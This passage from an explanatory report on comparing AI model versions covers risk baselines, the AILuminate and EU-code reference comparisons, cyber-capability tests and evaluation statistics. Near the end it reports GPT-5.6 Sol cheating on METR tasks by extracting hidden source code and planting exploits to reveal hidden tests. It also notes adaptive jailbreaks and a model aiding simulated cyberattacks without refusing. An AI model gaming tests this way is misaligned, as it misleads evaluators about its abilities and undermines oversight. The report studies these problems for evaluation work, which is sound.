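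The comparison group in Boston worked roughly as people did before chatbots became common. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets some of its baselines by year. A model reaches the "High" grade in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". In AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High grade if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". One sign of the "Critical" grade is that models improve by a whole generation in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

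The date also helps OpenAI decide which risks the framework should track. One criterion is that a risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without advanced AI. The framework again gives 2021 as an example of the date. These dates may change. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but in August the company was rewriting it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

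A fixed baseline stays the same when a new model comes out. A moving baseline includes the models people can already use, so it rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which one they refer to. Comparing a model with either baseline gives its marginal risk, which is the difference in risk from that baseline, rather than its absolute risk, which is the total.

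The choice of baseline makes a large difference over a series of releases. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools, and each of five new models adds 4 percentage points. Suppose also that the developer requires stronger safeguards if a model adds 10 points or more.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Added since the previous release | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
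| First | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

The third release requires stronger safeguards with the fixed baseline, but no release does with a moving baseline, even though novices end up five times as likely to succeed. The moving baseline is even more misleading in relative terms. A steady rise in the success rate looks like a slowdown because the first release multiplies the rate by 1.8 and the fifth by only 1.19.

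Small steps are also harder to measure. A trial would need about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 9% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more than 1,700 in each group for the last step, from 21% to 25%, but only about 50 for the whole rise from 5% to 25%. A trial the size of the one in Boston would probably detect the total increase but miss every step. A developer that compared each release only with the one before could therefore truthfully report five times in a row that it had found no significant difference.

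Fixed baselines also have weaknesses. A new trial cannot reproduce the conditions of 2021, because testers can block AI tools but cannot remove what participants have already learned from using them, and some people get around the block. In Boston, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but excluding such participants will become harder as AI tools spread into ordinary software. A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between new releases once they are all far above it. In the invented series, the fourth and fifth releases both exceed the limit, and only a comparison between them would show that the risk was still rising.

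### The case for judging each release by what it adds

Marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and past data are thin. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how likely a harm is without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. It then estimates how much the models add. This is a marginal calculation with a fixed, no-AI baseline, and it does not allow the total to creep up unnoticed. (It works less well for loss of control over an AI system, a risk that has no earlier version without AI.)

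The dispute is mainly about whether to count other AI models in the baseline, and there is a good argument for doing so. If a sixth developer releases a model that also lets 25% of novices succeed, it adds 20 percentage points compared with 2021. But if anyone can already use the fifth model for free, restricting the sixth may prevent hardly any attacks and would turn away some legitimate users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download, on the grounds that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. The report also warns of "risk creep" under the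 marginal approach, and leaves the question open.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework grades capability against baselines with fixed dates, but its safeguards can depend on what other developers do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

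### The case against

The argument for the sixth model depends on the two models being interchangeable, and Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. An attacker may not know that a less protected model exists, or may find it harder to use. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. A developer would also have to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, and it is often unsure of both for its own model. For accidents such as harmful medical advice, the harm depends on how many people are exposed, so a second product that is no less safe than the first could double the harm if it has as many users.

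A mistake with a downloadable model is also permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not weights that others have copied. It accepts comparisons with other models as one source of evidence, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. It specifically rejects justifying an open release by comparing it with the same company's previous one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its protections.

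When several actors could each cause a harm alone, the risks they each add also sum to less than the total risk. A reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives an invented example in which three developers try to build a superintelligent AI. The total risk of catastrophe is 89.28% with all three and 86.4% with only two, which fits an 80% chance of success for each developer and a 90% chance of catastrophe if any of them succeeds. Each developer can correctly claim to add only 2.88 percentage points, but the three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total.

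This could affect Meta's framework, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who gets cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

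The marginal view is most convincing for a single model that is no more capable than one already in wide use, with similar access and similar users. It works poorly for a series of models, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A developer can publish both the increase since the previous release and the increase since a fixed date, and use the second to decide which safeguards are necessary.

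OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow a decline in standards but not stop it. If a competitor blocks 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. If the competitor then fell to 40%, OpenAI could follow to 41%. The other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would have to prevent this. But the framework does not state whether OpenAI would measure that increase from its last adjustment or from the first.

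## Comparing a version with a reference system

Testers can decide whether a new version is safe enough by comparing it with a reference system that has already been assessed. If the two perform similarly on the same tests, conclusions about the reference may also hold for the new version. Medical regulators make similar comparisons with "predicate" devices, and rail engineers with reference systems.

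AILuminate, an industry benchmark, grades an AI system by comparing it with a reference system. Under the EU code, such a comparison determines which parts of a full assessment a developer can skip.

### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons, a non-profit association that produces AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation. Version 1.0 measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). These include violent crimes, weapons that kill indiscriminately, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, and unqualified advice on subjects such as health and law. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users with little or moderate knowledge, and each conversation is one prompt and one response.

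For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. Hiding the test prompts makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass. Language models trained as judges label each response as violating or not, and people check a small share of the labels. MLCommons also keeps secret how it combines the judges' verdicts, so that developers cannot exploit the method to get a perfect score.

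A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the standard. AILuminate divides this by the reference's score, and most of the grades depend on the resulting ratio. The reference combines the two open models with the lowest scores among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the higher of their two scores, both overall and in each hazard category. At least two small, widely available models therefore always get a Good or better, which keeps the grade within reach of ordinary developers.

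| Grade | Violating responses compared with the reference | If the reference violates in 2% of cases | If it violates in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison: at most 0.1% of all responses | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5x | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5x and 1.5x | Between 1% and 3% | Between 0.5% and 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5x to just under 3x | From 3% to just under 6% | From 1.5% to just under 3% |
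| Poor | 3x or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

Excellent is the only grade with an absolute limit. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as a score below 0.1%, but their formula also includes a score of exactly 0.1%. On 12,000 prompts, a system with exactly 12 violations would qualify under the formula but not under the description. The absolute limit could also conflict with the relative ones as models improve. Once the reference falls to 0.2%, half its score is 0.1%, so Very Good disappears as a separate grade. If the reference fell to 0.03%, a system at 0.1% would meet the conditions for both Excellent and Poor.

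### A lower grade for the same system

Suppose a chatbot gives 216 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts, a score of 1.8%. If the reference scores 2%, the chatbot's ratio is 0.9 and its grade is Good. A year later, better small models have lowered the reference score to 1%. The chatbot still gives 216 violating responses, but its ratio is now 1.8 and its grade drops to Fair.

The developer could even release a safer version and get a lower grade. A new version with a violation rate of 1.6% would have 24 fewer violations than the old one, but it would get a Fair against the improved reference. It would need a rate below 1.5% to keep the grade of Good.

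This is intentional. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. A buyer choosing between chatbots probably wants to know how each compares with what is available today. But someone following one product from version to version could mistake progress in other systems for a regression in the product. To avoid this, the developer can publish the percentage behind each grade and regrade the old version against the new reference.

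### How mistakes by the judges affect the grade

Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the automated judges the largest source of error in AILuminate. MLCommons designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to many false alarms. It measures the reference system with the same judges, which Ghosh and colleagues say substantially reduces the effect of the judges' mistakes on grades. They also warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

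False alarms push the ratio towards 1 even when the same judges score both systems. Suppose the judges catch every violation but also flag 2% of harmless responses. A system that violates in 2% of cases would score about 4%, and a reference that violates in 1% would score about 3%. The true ratio is 2, which is graded Fair, but the measured ratio is 1.33, which is graded Good. For a very safe system, the same error would lower the grade. A system that violates in 0.4% of cases has a true ratio of 0.4, which is graded Very Good, but its measured ratio would be 0.8, which is only Good.

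The absolute limit for Excellent is even more sensitive to false alarms. With these judges, a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would get about 240 false alarms, 20 times the number allowed. It could reach Excellent only if people corrected the labels.

Grades for single hazards are also less certain because they rest on fewer prompts. If MLCommons spread the 12,000 prompts evenly, each category would have 1,000. A chatbot with 18 violations in one category could plausibly have a true violation rate from 1.1% to 2.8%. If the reference system's rate were 1%, that range would cover most of the Fair grade and part of Good.

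### Results so far and later versions

The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, as of September 2025, cover 15 systems. Four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none is graded Excellent. Most of the systems are models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current products.

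The list includes two models from Mistral, each tested with and without a filter on its output. Both are graded Good with the filter and Fair without it, so a comparison of two versions could be misleading if only one of them had such a filter.

The results also show how much the choice of reference matters. Google's Gemma 2 9b, a small open model, got a grade of Very Good, so it must have had at most half as many violations as the reference. If MLCommons had used the better of its two reference models instead of the worse, all the relative limits would have been at least twice as strict.

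MLCommons has since added a French version and has been working on Chinese and Hindi ones. It has also published a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which compares a system's safety under attack with its safety under ordinary prompts. The original benchmark is a poor measure of resistance to determined attackers. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, PRISM Eval, a testing company, adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A version can therefore match the reference on fixed prompts and still be much easier to jailbreak.

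### Safe reference models in the EU code

Under the EU code, a comparison can exempt a developer from part of a full assessment. The European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

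Appendix 2 of that chapter sets three conditions for a "safe reference model":

- The model was on the market before the chapter came out, or the developer has completed the full assessment, found the risk acceptable and given the AI Office its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, tools and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, it assumes it only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
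- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model must meet three further conditions to count as "similarly safe or safer":

- After looking for possible risks, the developer does not foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
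- No known difference between the models, and no other evidence, gives reason to expect a material increase in risk.

Both statuses apply to one risk at a time. A version could be similarly safe for biological weapons but need a full assessment for cyberattacks. The comparison is also between single versions, although elsewhere the code often uses "model" for all the versions that together create a risk. A developer therefore cannot combine the best refusal rate from one version of the reference with the capability scores from another.

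If the new model qualifies, the developer does not need to have independent evaluators test it for that risk. After release, the developer also does not need to give outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), similarly safe models can also be exempt from publishing summaries. The developer still has to look for risks and run the light benchmarks.

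*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) illustrates the exemption's purpose with three Claude models of different sizes. Anthropic could concentrate on the largest, Opus, and do little extra for Sonnet and Haiku if they had similar safeguards. The exemption works well for smaller models like these. It is less useful for a clearly more capable successor, because it will exceed the reference system's scores. The exemption could save time for a minor update, like those to GPT-6 Luna, if capability had barely changed.

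A new model that is only as capable as the reference can easily fail the benchmark condition by chance. If chance decides which of the two scores higher on each of ten independent benchmarks, the new model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring no higher than the reference on all ten. Some tolerance is therefore necessary, but the appendix also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors and missing information about the reference. With an uncertainty of three points, a cautious developer might want the new model to score three points lower than the reference, while a lenient one might accept a score one point higher. The appendix gives no figure for either the tolerance or the margin.

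### References that qualified by date

A model that was on the market before the code came out can be a reference without undergoing the code's full assessment. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then available in the EU. Each could qualify as a reference for its own developer if it met the other two conditions.

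Without this rule, developers would have had no references when the code came out, because no model had completed the new process. Months of public use can also reveal problems that a laboratory test misses.

But a model's release date is not evidence that it is safe. Rare misuse may go unnoticed, and a low yearly probability of catastrophe is hard to estimate from the lack of known ones. Developers also did not always publish their tests on time. Campos points out that Gemini 2.5 came out well before its system card, and that it was unclear whether Google had run the tests before the release. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, so a developer could use one as a reference before it complies.

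The effect on current flagships is probably small, because they are much more capable than the models of mid-2025. The rule matters more for small, cheap models, which may score no higher than o3 or Claude 4 Opus did. Fully assessing the old reference would be worthwhile for these models, since one assessment could support several later comparisons.

### When a reference loses its status

A model can lose its status as a safe reference model, for example if new attacks show that its risks are no longer acceptable. Under the EU code, the developer then has six months to find another for each model that relied on it. Otherwise, the developer must treat those models as subject to the whole chapter and complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

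The developer could release further versions before this deadline. The problem that disqualified the reference may also affect the models that resemble it. Other provisions can require faster action. If a risk is unacceptable or may soon become so, the developer must respond, for instance by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

To act quickly, the developer has to know which models depend on which reference. A register listing the exact snapshots, risk, scores and date of each comparison would be enough.

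### How small losses add up

Small losses of safe behaviour can add up from version to version, just as small gains in capability do. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the developer accepts a new version if its refusal rate is at most 1 percentage point lower than the last version's. After ten releases that each pass this test, the refusal rate could be down to 85%. The model would then answer 150 of 1,000 harmful requests instead of 50.

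Rules based on ratios can allow violations to increase faster. AILuminate's reference tends to become stricter because it follows the best small models. But if a developer applied the same grades with its own previous version as the reference, and each version had 1.45 times as many violations as the last, every release would be graded Good. The third release after the original would have about three times the original's violations and would be graded Poor against it.

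Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a series of updates to medical AI under different approval rules. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not control the rate of mistaken approvals. Two rules that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

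The solution is for the developer to compare every version with the original and to state the allowed margin in advance. If the original refuses 95% and the margin is 2 points, no later version may fall below 93%, so the total loss can't exceed 2 points however many versions follow. In the series above, the second release would just pass at 93% and the third would fail at 92%.

The test must also be large enough to show that a version is above the limit, rather than merely fail to find a significant loss. Suppose a new version refuses 940 of 1,000 harmful requests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.5% to 95.5%, so the true rate could be below 93%. If it refuses 3,760 of 4,000, the rate is still 94%, but the interval runs from 93.3% to 94.7%, and the version passes. (This treats the original's 95% as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in that figure would require a larger test.)

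A fixed reference needs some maintenance because users' requests change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that error controls for repeated tests can fail when the data change. The developer should therefore keep the original version working and run it on new prompts alongside the latest one. A fixed limit can also allow a large loss after an improvement. If the fifth release refuses 99%, the sixth could drop to 93% and still pass. The developer can prevent this by raising the limit whenever a version does better and never lowering it.

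Whether the EU code prevents such a chain depends on how the AI Office reads Appendix 2. If a developer compares every new version with the same fully assessed model, the versions cannot drift far from it. They could drift further if the developer used each similarly safe model as the reference for the next one. A reference that came out after the code must have completed the full assessment. The developer may have skipped parts of that assessment for a similarly safe model, which suggests that the model should not qualify as a reference. But a developer could argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions still counts as complete. An explicit rule that only models without such exemptions can serve as references would remove the ambiguity.

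### How the US government compares foreign models with American ones

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses American models as references for foreign ones. On 23 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

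The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far a model gets towards a full attack. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes also included GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model.

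| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities with the most severe type of exploit, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 is far behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, so it looks weak or strong depending on the reference. Neither comparison shows how dangerous it is. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. With ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, which probably made the attack easier than a real one.

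The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public versions have these safeguards. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without refusing. The scores therefore compare the models' capability, not how much each would help an ordinary attacker.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models in the comparison are unnamed. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the comparison or check whether a later version of Kimi has caught up with the same models. An average can also hide large differences between the reference models.

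CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from earlier that month, is easier to check because it names its reference systems and gives a standard error for most scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published results to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

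Between the two reports, GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% to 24.4%, probably because of a difference in the test setup. Its gap to the American reference grew from 36 points, measured against the best model, to 52 points, measured against the average of the leading models. Because the reference changed, and probably the setup too, the wider gap is not evidence of a change in GLM-5.2 itself.

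The choice of tests can matter as much as the choice of reference. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, presented its V4 model as roughly equal in capability to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points to an independent index on which the gap between Chinese and American models has stayed fairly steady. Some of CAISI's tests are not public, which makes it hard for developers to train their models on them but also hard for outsiders to check the results.

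## Making the scores of two versions comparable

Two versions of a model can get different scores simply because testers ran them differently, just as GLM-5.2's score probably changed with the test setup. Before crediting a gain to the new version, testers need to know that the test conditions match and that the gain is larger than chance would easily produce.

### What to hold fixed and what to report

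Any of the conditions below can make two equally capable versions look different, or hide a real difference.

| Condition | How it can mislead | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The new version gets a corrected or easier set | Run both versions on the same edition of the test |
| Harness and tools | Only the new version can run code or keep notes | Use the same harness and tools, or report a score for each combination |
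| Token and time budget | The old version runs out before it finishes | Set the same limit and report how often each version reaches it |
| Number of attempts | The new version gets eight tries, the old one gets one | Give scores for the same number of tries |
| Judge | A stricter grader marks the new version | Regrade both versions' answers with one grader |
| Refusals | The new version declines tasks that it could do | Report refusals separately, or test helpful-only variants |
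| Elicitation effort | Testers improve the prompts for the new version only | Spend similar effort on both and describe it |

Two versions with the same token budget do not always get the same number of steps. A version that writes half as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per step can take twice as many steps. Having more steps is a real advantage, but it differs from being better at each step. Scores at several budgets would help to distinguish the two.

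Unequal elicitation can easily produce a gain of a few points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. How well a harness suited a model varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If this variation follows a bell curve, a developer that tries five harnesses on its new version and keeps the best one will gain about 4 points on average (1.16 × 3.5). If it tries only one harness on the old version, the new version will appear about 4 points better even when the two are equally capable.

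### One harness for both versions, or the best for each?

Whether both versions should run in the same harness depends on the purpose of the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes between how models produce answers and how evaluators score them. Scoring criteria and graders should always be the same. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a model's results on a prompt that suits it badly are a poor measure of its abilities.

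Testing the two models in a common harness shows how they differ under the same conditions. Testing each in the harness that suits it best shows how much it can do for a skilled user, which matters more for dangerous capabilities because an attacker can choose the harness too. A developer may also want to test each version in the harness its users get, to measure how the product has changed.

A shared harness can still favour one version. If the developer built it around the old version's behaviour, the new version may score lower than it could. Testing both versions in both harnesses can show this. Suppose the old version scores 40% in the old harness and the new version scores 65% in a new one. If the old version scores 52% in the new harness, changing the model accounts for 13 of the 25 points gained. If the new version scores only 46% in the old harness, changing the model adds just 6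 points in that harness. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the new harness raises the new version's score more than the old version's.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so it can continue.

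| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, come from different levels of effort. The Provider Adapter raises the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. Effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness, but more effort doesn't always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter harness, all the scores are so close to 100% that the test barely separates the effort levels.

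OpenAI had argued for such settings before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which investigates why the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

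OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because they match real use in ChatGPT and Codex. The company has an interest in higher scores, but it already used both settings in its products and did not invent them for the games. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and because the shared interface allows consistent comparisons between companies. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score with clear labels. It called Astra a major advance but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

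TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase. For a comparison with context management on both sides, the nearest figure for Sol is OpenAI's 38.3%. But that figure comes from the public games, on which Sol also did better in the official harness, so comparing it with 99.9% would mix two sets of tasks.

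### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Even with the same tasks and harness, the result can depend on what counts as a success. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

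| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

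METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

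The main difficulty in comparing versions is a difference in how often they cheat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Under the most generous rule for scoring cheating, Sol's horizon would be more than 20 times as long.

An invented example with 100 tasks shows how this happens. The old version solves 50 honestly, cheats on 4 and fails 46. The new one also solves 50 honestly, but cheats on 20 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, both score 50%. If it counts as success, the scores are 54% and 70%. If testers discard the cheating attempts, the scores are 52% and 62.5%. Publishing all three pairs along with the cheating rates would let readers see how much the comparison depends on the scoring rule. A better remedy is to fix the exploitable tasks and run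 both versions again. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so both versions should get the same wording.

### Is a three-point gain real?

Suppose the old version answers 70% of 500 questions correctly and the new version answers 73%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which set out the statistics that much later work builds on, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error then describes how much a result would typically vary from one sample to another.

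If testers treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 500), or about 2.9 points. A gain of 3 points is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a gain of about 5.6 points (1.96 standard errors).

Both versions answered the same questions, and most questions are easy or hard for both. A paired analysis uses this by looking at the change on each question. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the new version gets 35 right that the old one got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the old one got right. The net gain is 15 questions, or 3 points. The variance of the change per question is (35 + 20) / 500 − 0.03², or about 0.109, so the standard error is √(0.109 / 500), or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. It excludes zero, so the gain is just detectable.

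However, an exact sign test, which considers only the 55 questions whose results changed, just misses the 5% significance level. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would occur about 6% of the time. Testers should therefore choose the method before they see the results.

Pairing helps less when the versions succeed on different questions. If the new version had gained 100 questions and lost 85, the net gain would still be 3 points, but the standard error would be 2.7. Outsiders usually cannot do this calculation because they see only the totals. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compares many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers and offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. Here that would be about 2 points, so a reader who knew only the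 two totals should not take a gain of less than 4 points as established.

Testers can also work out in advance how many questions they need. If the two versions agree as often as in the 35-to-20 example, a true gain of 3 points would be significant only slightly more than half the time with 500 questions. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 950 questions. Miller gets 969 in a similar example and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

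### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but many tests contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so five related questions provide less information than five independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for clusters made the standard error three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

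The result for the 500 questions could easily change if the questions were clustered. If they came from 100 passages with five questions each, and the changes within a passage had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5, to 2.2 points. The confidence interval would then include zero.

Answers also vary from run to run. Wang separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of test questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the run-to-run noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, the smallest difference a typical comparison can detect without pairing or averaging is about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

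A model's temperature controls the randomness of its output. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the variation, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores vary more between questions.

Repeated runs cannot replace more questions. Ten runs of 500 questions give 5,000 answers, but the test still covers only 500 questions, and treating the answers as independent would make the result look far too precise. The confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only the variation between runs. In Messing's reanalysis, these intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but when the intervals also include the variation between tasks and harnesses, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

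CAISI applied a more elaborate statistical model to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods do. A simpler check is to run the old version twice and analyse the results as if they came from two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. If the analysis regularly finds a difference between the two runs, the error bars are too small or the setup is unstable.

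### When the answers enter the training data

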